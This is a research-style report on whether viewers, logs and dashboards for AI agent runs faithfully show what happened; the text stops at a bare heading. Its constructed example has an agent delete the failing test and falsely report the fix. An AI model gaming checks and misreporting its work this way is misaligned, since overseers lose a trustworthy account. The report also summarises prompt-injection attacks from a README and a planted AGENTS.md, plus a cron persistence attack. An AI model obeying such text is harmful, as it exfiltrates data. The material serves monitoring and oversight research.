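# Faithfulness of interfaces for inspecting and debugging AI agent runs

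## What do people see of an agent run, and what would make it faithful?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading their results as it goes, until it stops. It uses the tools to do things such as run commands, edit files and open web pages. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the last action. Runs can last hours or days, so the person who started one seldom watches it. They learn what happened from an interface, such as a trace viewer, debugger or dashboard, or from the agent's final message. Software records some of what happened, stores it, shortens it and lays it out on the screen, and each of these steps can lose or change information.

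A display is faithful, roughly, when it matches what happened in the run. This definition needs refining because a display can mislead without containing anything false, and one that omits most of a run can still answer its reader's question.

### The agent loop and a run of ten events

Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, divide a coding agent into three components: the language model, the tools, and the program that connects them, usually called the scaffold or harness. The agent runs in a loop. In each turn, the scaffold sends a prompt to the model, the model responds, the scaffold carries out the tool call in the response (the request to run a command or edit a file), and the tool returns its output. The scaffold then adds the output to the history and builds the next prompt from it. In Hutter and Pradel's minimal example, the main loop takes four lines of Python, not counting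 the lines that connect their debugger. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent similarly, and adds that the loop also manages the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at one time.

The model emits text and the scaffold acts on it, so the model never touches a file directly. When a file disappears, the cause may be the model's request, the scaffold's code or the tool, and a developer has to tell these apart to know where to look. The scaffold usually also writes the log (the stored record of events in the run), so one fault in the scaffold can affect both the run and its record.

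Real runs are too long to print. Hutter and Pradel cite mean lengths between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens (words or fragments of words), depending on the agent. The example here is therefore a constructed run, short enough to check by hand. In it, a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and ten events follow, counting each tool call and its result as one event.

| Event | What happened | Source | Item in the viewer |
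|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request arrives: repair the failing test of the discount function | User | "Task: repair failing test" |
| 2 | The test suite runs; one test fails | Agent, by tool call | "Ran tests: 1 failed" |
| 3 | The test file opens | Agent, by tool call | "Read test file" |
| 4 | The source file opens | Agent, by tool call | "Read source file" |
| 5 | The source file changes | Agent, by tool call | "Edited source file" |
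| 6 | The suite runs again; the test still fails | Agent, by tool call | "Ran tests: 1 failed" |
| 7 | The oldest tool results drop out of the model's context | Scaffold | none |
| 8 | A shell command deletes the test file | Agent, by tool call | none |
| 9 | The suite runs, finds no tests and prints "0 failed" | Agent, by tool call | none |
| none | | | "Tests passed" |
| 10 | The agent writes: "I fixed the failing test" | Agent | The message in full |

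### Five stages from the run to the reader

Information about an agent run reaches a reader in five stages: event, capture, storage, condensation and display. An event is a change in the world or an exchange of messages, and it happens whether or not software records it.

A capture point is the place in the system where software observes events for the log. Developers who attach Hutter and Pradel's debugger insert calls before and after each model query and each tool call. In the constructed run, nobody placed such a call around the code that trims the context, so the trimming leaves no record. A capture point elsewhere, such as in the operating system, would miss other things. Capture can also shorten what it records. In *AgentTrace*, AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) wrap each public method of an agent program so that it emits one record when it starts and another when it completes. These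 records hold summaries of the arguments and the result, so any details the summaries omit are lost before storage.

Storage can cause a different kind of loss, because records may go to different places. AlSayyad and colleagues' system writes method calls and model reasoning to a text file, but sends requests to web services and databases mainly to a separate tracing service, with an option to copy them to the file. If that option is off, a person who opens only the file will find no outbound requests and have no particular reason to suspect there were any. Storage works well in the constructed run, where the log holds nine of the ten events, all except the trimming.

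Condensation makes the log short enough to read. Hutter and Pradel use a language model to reduce each event to one sentence, instructing it to skip repeated boilerplate and highlight what differs from the preceding event. In the constructed run, condensation introduces two errors. The condensing software files the deletion under minor shell commands, which the viewer hides, and a summarising model turns the test runner's "0 failed" into "Tests passed".

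Display is the last stage, and it decides what a person sees first. Many viewers keep the full record a click away, as AgentStepper does in its inspector window. However, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and heuristic judgement, so for much of a run people may read only what the viewer shows first.

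Kinds of viewer differ in what they show in that top layer. A trace viewer shows a trace, which is a log divided into timed steps, called spans, and arranged by which step started which. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the tracing software Langfuse records each span's identifier, kind (model call, tool call, memory access and so on), status, start time and duration, plus its input and output if a filter lets them through. A typical run in that paper has tens to a few hundred spans. The deletion of the test would appear in such a trace as a shell command that succeeded in a few milliseconds. If the filter had removed the input, the reader could not tell which command had run.

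A debugger lets a person watch a run as it happens and intervene. AgentStepper displays two conversations side by side, the scaffold's with the model and the scaffold's with the tools. It can pause before and after every event, and at each pause the developer can edit the prompt, the response, the tool call or the tool's output. A separate panel lists the code changes after each tool call. These come from the state of the files, not the agent's messages, so the panel would show the deletion even if every one-sentence summary omitted it.

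A dashboard covers many runs at once. The one in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) draws each agent at a desk in an office. Behind each desk are a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline in clock time, token counts for each model call, a terminal stream and file previews. Dashboards mostly show totals, which can be wrong even when every underlying record is right. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines logs that repeat each message's token usage on every record belonging to that message. Simply adding up the records overstated one session's tokens by a factor of 3.49.

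### Faithfulness as a relation between events and display

Faithfulness relates the relevant events of a run to the items on a display. An item matches an event when it describes that event without error. An omission is an event with no matching item, and an invention is an item with no matching event. These definitions give two rates, one for omissions and one for inventions.

Omission rate = events not shown / events

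Invention rate = items without an event / items shown

The constructed viewer shows eight items. Seven match different events among the ten relevant ones, and one, "Tests passed", matches no event. The viewer's coverage, the share of relevant events it contains, is therefore 7/10, its omission rate is 3/10, and its invention rate is 1/8. In information retrieval, coverage is called recall, and one minus the invention rate is called precision.

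Anyone who reports these numbers has to state the choices behind them, including the matching rule and the unit counted. A lenient judge might accept "Tests passed" as a clumsy description of the last test run. Omission would then fall to 2/10 and invention to zero, and the worst line on the screen would no longer count as an error. The strict rule seems right here, since no test passed. The unit also changes the count. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's parser counts each block of content as one event and finds 16,737 events in ten transcripts (a transcript is the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in a run). A trace viewer would count spans and get a different number.

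The choice of baseline is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose ten events occur, the log records nine, and the viewer matches seven of those. A tester who compares the viewer with the log reports an omission rate of 2/9, about 22 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Coverage multiplies along the stages (9/10 at capture, 7/9 at condensation, 7/10 overall), so a test that treats the log as complete measures only the loss at condensation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, found that trace completeness has neither an agreed definition nor an established way to obtain the true set of events, because the missing part of a trace is unrecorded. The practical route they see is to score the system under test against an exhaustive trace produced by a reference scaffold. The two rates above are therefore working definitions, which are simple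 to compute once somebody has supplied the true set of events.

Language models do invent values in working systems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used one to extract numbers from tool results, and in one batch it produced a value of 41 that no tool had returned. The runs still succeeded as often as before, so a test of task success would not have exposed the error. They now accept an extracted value only if it appears verbatim in the source.

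A display with both rates at zero can still be unfaithful, because it can put true items in the wrong order. For example, a better viewer could list all ten events and print the test runner's own line, "0 failed", but wrongly place the deletion after the last test run. A reader would then mistake the deletion for cleanup after a clean result. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that once execution crosses from one process to another, the fact that two events are next to each other in a transcript is weak evidence that one caused the other, and that unsynchronised clocks can put timestamps in the wrong order.

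A faithful display must also show the source of each record. If the agent ends its run by writing "I fixed the failing test", the display is accurate as long as it presents that sentence as something the agent wrote. If it shows the same claim as a green badge next to the test results, the claim appears to come from the test runner. Wang and colleagues classify records by source: the runtime emits instrumented records, a model or a person assigns inferred ones afterwards, and the agent itself supplies declared ones, which they consider the weakest. The display also needs to label what the scaffold did, because an agent that reopens a file looks forgetful to anyone who does not know that the scaffold had removed the first reading from its context.

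Last, a faithful display shows where its record is incomplete. Jarmak describes an agent that decides to create a support ticket. The runtime records that it dispatched the call and the ticket service creates the ticket, but the worker process dies before the runtime stores the result. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may lack the call, or show a request without an answer. A faithful record shows the dispatch, marks the result as unknown, and leaves open whether to try again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp put an "honesty watermark" on their observer page that gives the point in the log up to which the page is current and the number of malformed lines the parser set aside. They also found that an earlier version of their software had printed "complete list" above a store that had already discarded some of its contents.

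Pakhomov and Nijkamp have some evidence that such marks change what a reader does, though their reader was a language model. The model had to add up numbers scattered over 120 linked files, working from a condensed view that carried a running total, and it failed in 5 of 30 runs. In all five, the displayed total was correct, but the view did not show whether it included the last file, which the model had just read, and the model added that file's number a second time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp then added a note to each total naming the last file it covered, and repeated the five failed runs along with five successful ones. All ten gave the right answer. They treat the repeat runs as a check on the repair, not as independent confirmation, which is fair for ten runs. Still, the test isolates the effect of the missing note well, because nothing in the original view was false.

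### Why the answer depends on the reader's question

The two rates weight every event equally, even though some events matter more than others. Suppose a second viewer of the constructed run omits the context trimming and the two file reads. Its omission rate is also 3/10, but it would be much better for checking whether the agent repaired the function, because the first viewer omits the deletion of the test.

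We can calculate the rate for a particular question by counting only the events that the true answer depends on. Whether the agent repaired the function depends on four events: the edit, the failed test run after it, the deletion and the empty last run. The first viewer shows two of them, and its invented item supplies a wrong answer in place of the missing events. Which files the agent read before the edit depends on three events, and the viewer shows all three. The run's cost depends on the tokens billed, and if the viewer takes that total from the provider's usage figures, the total is correct whether or not the viewer shows the deletion. So a display is faithful for a given question when the answer it supports agrees with the answer from the full set of events, or when it marks the question as one that it can't settle.

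In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's measurements, how well the tail of a log served a reader depended on the question. Two language models read the tail of each of twelve real logs, up to 100,000 characters, and answered questions about the run. They scored 0.83 out of 1 when asked for the user's latest request, because the tail keeps recent material, but only 0.13 to 0.20 when asked which files the agent had touched in the whole run. A condensed view built from the entire log raised the score on files to about 1. Across all six types of question, the condensed view scored 0.85 to 0.87, against 0.48 for the raw tail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp caution that they designed the questions together with the view's fields, and that a view can be made as small as one likes by leaving out whatever the test does not ask about. The condensed view might therefore lack the information needed to answer other types of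 question.

People outside the development team often ask the seventh question. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows that an agent sent a message. The history may be complete for a developer who wants to reproduce a failure. But the person whose data was in the message wants to know which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the action and who can retract it. The history may include none of that, even though everything in it is true.

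Judging faithfulness relative to a question requires different standards for different stages. Otherwise, a builder could excuse any omission by naming a question it does not affect. Capture and storage should aim for wide coverage, because they take place before anyone has asked anything, and after an accident people ask questions nobody planned for. Condensation can be selective, provided that the display marks what it has dropped and offers a way back to the log. Jarmak's design works this way, with a stream of typed events as the durable record and the transcript as one view derived from it. She concedes that no controlled study has compared such records with plain transcripts. Coverage should still have limits, since both Jarmak and *When Agents Act Unwatched* warn that rich logs expose private data and workers' activity to people with no need to see them.

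No condensed view will be faithful for every question. In another possible run, the agent corrects the function with a one-line shell command after the second failed test, and the test then really does pass. The condensing software hides minor shell commands, so this run produces the same eight items as the run with the deletion, and a reader cannot tell from the screen which of the two took place. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue more generally that any interpretation of a language-processing model is an approximation that loses information, so it will always depart from what it describes in some cases. They conclude that methods would mostly fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, and they call for degrees of faithfulness by task and by type of input. For viewers, the degree of faithfulness should correspondingly be judged by type of question.

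### Plausible, readable, unaltered

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned that people confuse plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process it describes. "Tests passed" is highly plausible because repairs usually end that way. When it is false, it does more harm than a garbled item, which would at least lead the reader to check the log.

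Jacovi and Goldberg also explain why success among users does not establish faithfulness. Software could claim to highlight the words on which a model based its answer, but actually highlight random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since a person able to judge would not have needed the interpretation. This is only partly true for agent runs. A reader who has only the viewer cannot judge its faithfulness, but events also leave traces outside the viewer. A second observer can check the project's version history and see that the test file is gone.

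Readability is separate from faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues had eight people answer questions about agent runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93 per cent correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, so the study compared how they arranged it. The results would be the same if both interfaces omitted the same event, unless one of the questions concerned that event.

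Integrity, which means that nobody has changed a stored record since software wrote it, is also independent of faithfulness. *NovaFabric* (2026) observes that several tracing systems for agents do not seal the trace against later changes, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the works they surveyed. A cryptographic seal on the constructed log would prove that its nine events are the ones the software stored, but it would not reveal the event that the software never captured.

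A viewer is faithful when it agrees with events that an outside observer could in principle have seen, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the reasoning process behind a prediction. AlSayyad and colleagues ask for both, requiring a log to be faithful to the agent's "internal and external behavior", but they measure neither. *NovaFabric* records what the agent and its tools did at the boundary of the system and does not claim to reconstruct the reasoning inside. Viewers often print the model's chain of thought, the text it writes as reasoning before it acts. A viewer that prints this text word for word is faithful only to the fact that the model wrote it. Wang and colleagues accordingly class a stated reason as a declared record, and hold that showing it to be the real reason requires replay or annotation, because the log contains only the statement.

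## Which events never reach the log?

In the constructed run, the log held nine of the ten events because nothing recorded the scaffold trimming the model's context. Logs lose events when no capture point observes them, or when software observes them but then discards some or all of the data because of a default setting, a length limit, a filter or a crash.

### What each capture point records

Developers mostly capture agent events in five places: a hook in the scaffold, a wrapper around a function, a proxy in front of the tools, a gateway in front of the model, and the operating-system kernel. The differences between them matter most when one action triggers others. Suppose an agent uses its shell tool to run a build script. The script starts a second program, which uploads a file to an outside server and prints nothing.

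| Capture point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold hook | The command that started the script, and the text the script printed | The second program and the upload |
| Wrapped function | A call to the method that runs commands, with its duration and a summary of its result | The second program and the upload |
| Tool proxy | Nothing, if the shell tool does not run behind the proxy | Everything |
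| Model-API gateway | The model's request for the command, and the printed text once it returns in the next prompt | How the command ran, the second program and the upload |
| Kernel | Both programs, the opening of the file and the network connection | The prompt that led to them |

A hook is a point at which the scaffold calls outside code, for instance before each tool call. Hooks can capture only the events for which the scaffold's makers provided them. Pi, the open-source scaffold that Hagar (2026) uses for experiments in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, has hooks before a turn, before each model call, and after it assembles the request for the provider. A scaffold with hooks only around tool calls would leave no record of the prompt. Khare notes in *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* that a hook may start after the session has begun, and that a provider may not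 expose context from the user's code editor.

AgentTrace, by AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, is unrelated to Khare's recorder of the same name for coding-agent sessions. It wraps the public methods of the agent program, or a shorter list if the developer supplies one, so internal methods leave no record of their own. The wrapper records errors as well as normal completions, and passes each error on so that the agent behaves as before. To capture outbound traffic, AgentTrace also patches common Python libraries for web requests, databases and caches. A command-line download tool that the agent starts from a shell does not use those libraries, so its request would leave no span.

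A tool proxy sits between the scaffold and its tools, typically tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The proxy keeps its own log, so a fault in the scaffold's logging code does not affect it. But the proxy records only the requests that pass through it. Pi's standard tools, for example, read, write and edit files and run shell commands. An agent could do all its work with built-in tools like these and leave an MCP proxy's log empty.

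A gateway between the scaffold and the model's provider can store the full text of every request. It would have revealed the trimming in the ten-event run, because the oldest tool results would be present in one request and absent from the next. However, the gateway receives a tool result only as the scaffold copied it into the prompt, so if the scaffold shortened the result, the gateway stores the short version. It also misses requests that a child process sends directly to another model provider, and any instructions that the provider adds after receiving a request.

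The kernel is the part of the operating system that starts programs, opens files and makes network connections. Programs request these services through system calls, so a child process can bypass a proxy but not the kernel. However, system calls don't show why a program made the request. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) observes that a monitor at this level cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. The kernel also handles only what happens on its own machine. When an agent creates a ticket in a remote service, the local kernel handles a connection and encrypted bytes, but the ticket exists elsewhere.

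### Joining model traffic with system calls

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which captures both the model's messages and the system calls without changes to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel first checks that each program will terminate and will not corrupt memory. Some of AgentSight's probes attach to the send and receive functions of encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where they copy prompts before encryption and responses after decryption. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections.

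The result is two unconnected streams of records, which AgentSight joins using three signals. It builds a tree of which process started which, and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants. It links actions to a model response that preceded them within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also searches the arguments of system calls for filenames, web addresses and commands that appeared in the response. A second language model then reads the joined record and writes a security analysis.

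In the build-script case, the model's response names the script but not the server that receives the file, so matching arguments would not connect the upload to the response. If the upload started twenty seconds into the build, it would also fall outside the time window, and only the process tree would link the two, by showing that the second program descends from the agent.

Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case by telling an agent to clone and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's password file to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and covered the whole sequence from the fetched page to the upload. The second model rated the sequence a likely attack. In another case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same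 wrong arguments, and the second model traced the loop to the tool error. In a third case, six coding agents worked together, and the 3,153 events left after merging showed agents waiting for each other's file locks.

These demonstrations show that the joined record can contain the evidence an investigator needs. Zheng and colleagues do not count how often AgentSight links an action to the wrong response or misses a link. Their claim that monitoring at the kernel leaves no system action unobserved is too strong, because their filter discards events from any process outside the agent's tree.

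*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. An agent writes a malicious script and adds an entry for it to the crontab, a list of commands that the scheduler cron runs at set times. An hour later, perhaps long after the agent has exited, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker. Cron is not a descendant of the agent's process, and an hour is far longer than half a second. The scaffold's log would show the agent adding the entry, but not cron running the script. Older kernel-level tools can trace the script back to the agent's process, but not to a specific prompt, because they treat an entire session as a single item.

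AgentLoupe tracks files as well as processes. When its probes detect a new prompt, the kernel-side program assigns a number to the thread that sent it, and child processes inherit that number. When a numbered process writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the number in a kernel table under the file's identity, and a process that later opens or executes the file receives the number. Network sockets pass it on in a similar way. Each event therefore reaches the log with a prompt's number attached, so nobody has to guess from timing which prompt it belongs to.

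In the cron test, AgentLoupe logged 165 entries over five model interactions and traced the late connection to the prompt that had produced the script. In a second test, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran the planted command while handling an ordinary request. AgentLoupe gave the new request its own number and stored a reference to the earlier one, which kept the two sessions separate but linked.

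Repeated measurements on three kinds of task show that both systems slow runs only modestly. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with and without AgentSight in 2025, and Bao and colleagues ran theirs five times per setting in 2026. The exact tasks and machines differed between the two studies.

| Added running time | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
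|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The AgentSight paper reports an overhead below 3 per cent. Its mean overhead was 2.9 per cent, but only one of its three tasks came in below 3 per cent. With so few runs, small differences mean little. In the 2026 test, for example, compilation was 0.1 per cent faster under AgentLoupe with its labels switched off than with no monitoring.

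The accuracy of AgentLoupe's labels matters more, and Bao and colleagues say they have not measured it. Labels could spread too far and connect a prompt to unrelated processes that happened to open the same file, or spread too little and miss processes that the prompt caused. For instance, the system does not follow handoffs through shared memory, and a reboot would presumably erase the labels because they are stored in kernel memory, not in the files. Users can also set labels to expire, which reduces noise but could hide a job scheduled for next month. The claim that AgentSight would fail both tests is based on its design. That argument is convincing for the cron case, but Bao and colleagues list a comparison of the two systems in the same environment as future work.

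### Content that recorders discard

A log can record that an event happened without recording its content. Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for data about how programs run. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies what a span, the record of a single operation, should contain for a model call or a tool call. The standard fields include the model's name, the token counts and the reasons the model stopped. The system instructions, the chat history and the model's output are opt-in, and the conventions state that tools "SHOULD NOT capture them by default". The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in.

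With these defaults, if the agent in the constructed run uses the shell tool both to run its tests and to delete the test file, the log contains several spans with the same tool name and no commands. Counting spans would show full coverage of these tool calls, but a reader could not tell from the log whether the agent repaired the function.

OpenTelemetry's stated reasons for the defaults are that such content is often large and sensitive, storing it costs money, and regulations or access rules may forbid keeping it beside operational data. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and putting references to it on the spans. The document lists a common format for those references as still to be defined.

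These rules may change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article on a vendor's site, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that they were still marked as under development there, with no official release by 21 August. The defaults above come from the text before the move. Under that text, existing tools should keep emitting their older version of the conventions unless a user opts into the newer one. Two tools that claim to support OpenTelemetry can therefore emit different fields, and a viewer that supports only one version may leave a column blank even though the log holds the value.

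Sampling, which means keeping only some traces to save money, loses whole spans or runs. OpenTelemetry asks tools to supply the facts that matter for this decision when a span begins, such as the operation and the requested model. At that moment nobody knows how the step will end, so a rule based on these facts cannot favour the runs that go wrong. If a system keeps each run independently with probability *p*, the chance that it keeps none of *k* faulty runs is:

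P(no faulty run kept) = (1 − p)^k

If a system keeps 10 per cent of runs, the chance that it keeps none of five faulty runs is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. OpenTelemetry recommends that code for uploading content should run whether or not sampling keeps the span. The content may then survive, but the reference to it is stored on the span and may be lost.

Length limits can remove part of a record. The conventions allow tools to shorten messages as long as the result remains valid JSON, the structured text format of the records, so a shortened message causes no parsing error to reveal the cut. The passage that permits this includes no instruction to mark where text is missing. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted-traffic record, but it handles the problem better because it flags records that lost bytes.

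Redaction removes secrets before storage or sharing. Khare's recorder checks field names and searches for patterns that resemble access keys, database connection strings and long hexadecimal values. Khare acknowledges that these patterns remove some harmless text, miss secrets in unfamiliar formats, and do nothing about data written before someone enabled them. Some of the harmless text may be useful for debugging. The version-control system Git identifies each saved change by a long hexadecimal value, so such a filter could remove the identifier that shows which version of the code the agent tested.

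To save time, recorders often collect events in memory and send them in batches. Jarmak notes that if the process crashes before it sends a batch, the events that would explain the failure may be lost. Losing one per cent of events at random is a minor nuisance, but a log that lacks the last second before every crash is close to useless for studying crashes. AlSayyad and colleagues reduce the risk of losing events to a broken connection by writing to a local file when remote export fails. They also designed their system so that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for most products, but it means that an agent can go on acting after its recorder has stopped. For a payment or a deletion, a developer might prefer the agent to stop when logging fails.

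### What the model actually read

A stored conversation can be complete and still differ from what the model received. The usual cause is compaction, in which the scaffold summarizes or removes older messages to keep the prompt within the model's context limit. The viewer may still show the original messages, so if compaction dropped an instruction not to delete tests, the model may appear to have ignored it.

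Scaffolds also add text that the user never sees. Hagar's TRACE framework lets researchers change one part of an agent at a time and record the effect. In an experiment on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, TRACE placed a one-sentence memory about the user, such as a liking for a particular publisher, in a hidden message before the question. Six models answered five questions under ten memory conditions, with ten repetitions each, for a total of 3,000 trials. The search results stayed the same, but naming a publisher in the hidden message raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A log of only the visible question and the answer would have omitted the cause.

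TRACE avoids this by recording the full context that the scaffold assembles before each model call and the exact request sent to the provider. It also logs every tool definition, the selection and insertion of each memory, and changes to workspace files. By default, Pi searches the machine for instruction files and extensions, so TRACE turns that search off and lists what each session loaded. Hagar disabled compaction in the experiment, so the results do not test the log on a compacted run. But the method should work there too, because comparing successive requests would show what the scaffold removed.

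Each TRACE record has two model names, the one the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. Hagar's reason for recording both is that a requested name may not refer to the same model over time. OpenTelemetry also has separate fields for the two names, and its examples pair a request for "gpt-4" with a response from "gpt-4-0613". If a log holds only the requested name, a developer investigating a sudden change in behaviour cannot tell whether the provider changed the model. Recording the reported name still relies on the provider to report it accurately. According to the OpenTelemetry conventions, the provider named in a span may also not be the one that runs the model, since some services pass requests on to others.

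### Records that show their gaps

A log can at least make its gaps visible. Jarmak's typed events record the dispatch of a call separately from its saved result, which helps when an agent appears to have sent the same payment instruction twice. The external effect, the payment itself, happens at the payment service between the dispatch and the saved result. Each of the following constructed cases could leave a transcript with two payment requests and one confirmation.

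| What happened | Dispatches | Payments at the service | Saved results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer displayed one request twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first request never arrived, and the retry succeeded | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The first payment succeeded, the worker died before saving the result, and the retry paid again | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The number of dispatches shows whether the agent's software sent one request or two, but not whether the customer paid twice, because a lost request and a lost confirmation both leave two dispatches and one saved result. Only the payment service's own record can show whether the customer paid twice. A typed log helps by identifying exactly what to ask the service.

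Some payment services protect against double payments. The client attaches a key to its request, and if the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without charging again. The key has to identify the payment. If each attempt got a new key, the service would treat a retry as a new payment, and if the key identified only the customer, the service could treat two genuine purchases as one. Logging the key with each dispatch also lets a reader see that two requests were attempts at the same payment.

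Jarmak tested a comparable failure in her own software. She killed a worker after it had requested a merge from a code-hosting service but before it had recorded completion. The simple version requested the merge again and reported success without alerting anyone. The guarded version recorded its intention before acting. After the restart, it found an intention with no recorded outcome, alerted a person and marked the workflow as failed. This demonstration covers only one system, but it illustrates well why a run marked as failed can be the more faithful record. Jarmak notes that if the software never records the external effect, typed events only present the same ambiguity more neatly.

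Khare proposes labels for individual facts. The examples in this table are constructed.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The recorder received the event | A test command with its output |
| Inferred | Software derived the fact from other events | "Tests passed", derived from "0 failed" |
| Missing | An expected event is absent | A tool call without a result |
| Truncated | The recorder kept only part of the data | The first page of a long test output |
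| Redacted | Software removed data before storage or sharing | A password in a command |
| Reconstructed | Software rebuilt a likely sequence afterwards | The order of events on two machines whose clocks disagree |
| Unknown | The available data cannot answer the question | Whether a payment went out twice |

The scheme is finer than the one in Wang and colleagues' survey, which separates records by who produced them. The scheme also applies to numbers. Khare's recorder estimates token use from the length of the text when the provider returns no figure, and the resulting cost can be wrong by 30 to 50 per cent. Without a label, such an estimate looks as reliable as a billed amount. "Missing" is the hardest label to apply, because software can detect a missing record only when another record implies that it should exist. For example, a tool call implies that there should be a result. But nothing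 in the constructed log implies that the scaffold trimmed the context, so that event would receive no label.

A statement of coverage for the whole run can fill this gap, because it describes what the recorder was able to observe and not which events it happened to find. Khare's sample statement reports that coverage of the provider is partial, that editor context was unavailable, and that the recorder did not observe network effects outside the proxy. For the constructed run, a statement might read:

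The log records model queries and tool calls, from the first prompt to the final message, and stores their content in full. It does not record changes the scaffold makes to the model's context, programs that shell commands start, or network traffic.

A developer puzzled by the agent's behaviour would learn from this that trimming is a possible explanation, even though the log does not record it. The statement is only as accurate as its author's understanding of the capture points, so it needs checking against events that a tester plants. Its wording also needs care, because a heading like "Capture complete", used in the demonstration on Khare's page, could mean that the recording has finished or that it has no gaps. Khare's labels are only a proposal so far. AgentTrace does not yet have a single measure of the quality of a session's evidence, though an open request in the project lists four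 possible grades: healthy, partial, unknown and invalid.

### How much to record

The obvious remedy for gaps is to record more, and the measurements above suggest that running time is not the main obstacle. Storage can be. Each request to a model repeats the earlier conversation, so the stored text grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If every turn adds *m* tokens and a run has *n* turns, the requests together contain this many tokens:

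m + 2m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1) / 2

A run of 100 turns that adds 1,000 tokens per turn produces 100,000 tokens of new text, but its requests total 5.05 million tokens because each one repeats the earlier messages. A recorder can avoid storing most of this repetition by saving each message once and listing, for every request, which messages it contained and in what order. The exact request can then be recovered from a log that takes up little more space than the conversation.

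Privacy is a harder problem. A probe that copies traffic before encryption collects whatever the agent sends, which may include customer records and the access keys in its requests. The kernel-level recorders with the widest coverage therefore also hold some of the most dangerous logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving developers, auditors and affected people different views, all linked to the same source record by an action identifier. An affected person could then see the action that concerned them, who was responsible and how to seek a correction, without seeing other people's data. The paper does not test this design. It also cites research showing that record-keeping for accountability can provoke resistance.

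OpenTelemetry's defaults seem reasonable for a chatbot, where the content is mostly private conversation. They suit agents less well, because the arguments of a tool call are often the only record of what the agent did. A better default for agents would keep the arguments and results of calls that change something, store them separately from other telemetry with a fixed deletion date, and make recording the rest of the conversation opt-in. Sorting calls this way takes work, since a shell command can do almost anything, and some secrets would still be recorded.

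Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market and by the organisation using it. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices.

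The EU AI Act's logging rules probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but are unlikely to cover an ordinary coding agent. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so other providers have to decide which events are relevant to risk. Rejecting an application is surely relevant, but a log with OpenTelemetry's default settings might record it only as a tool call, without the applicant, the decision or the information the model used.

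## What is lost when a log is condensed for reading?

Even when a log records every event in full, log viewers shorten it by collapsing steps, hiding some types of event, merging parallel agents into one sequence, showing a status instead of an output, and averaging many runs into one figure. Any of these can mislead a reader who sees no reason to open the full log.

The hidden deletion in the constructed run closely resembles a fault in a real product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, groups routine commands into short lines in its transcript view. Version 2.1.326 corrected a fault that had made these lines describe some commands that delete or overwrite files as searches or reads, according to the release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The mislabeled commands included `find` with the option `-delete`, which deletes the files it finds,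 and `cat a > b`, which replaces the contents of file b with those of file a. Both begin with a word that normally introduces a harmless command, so a classifier that looked only at the first word would make this mistake.

### Collapsing steps

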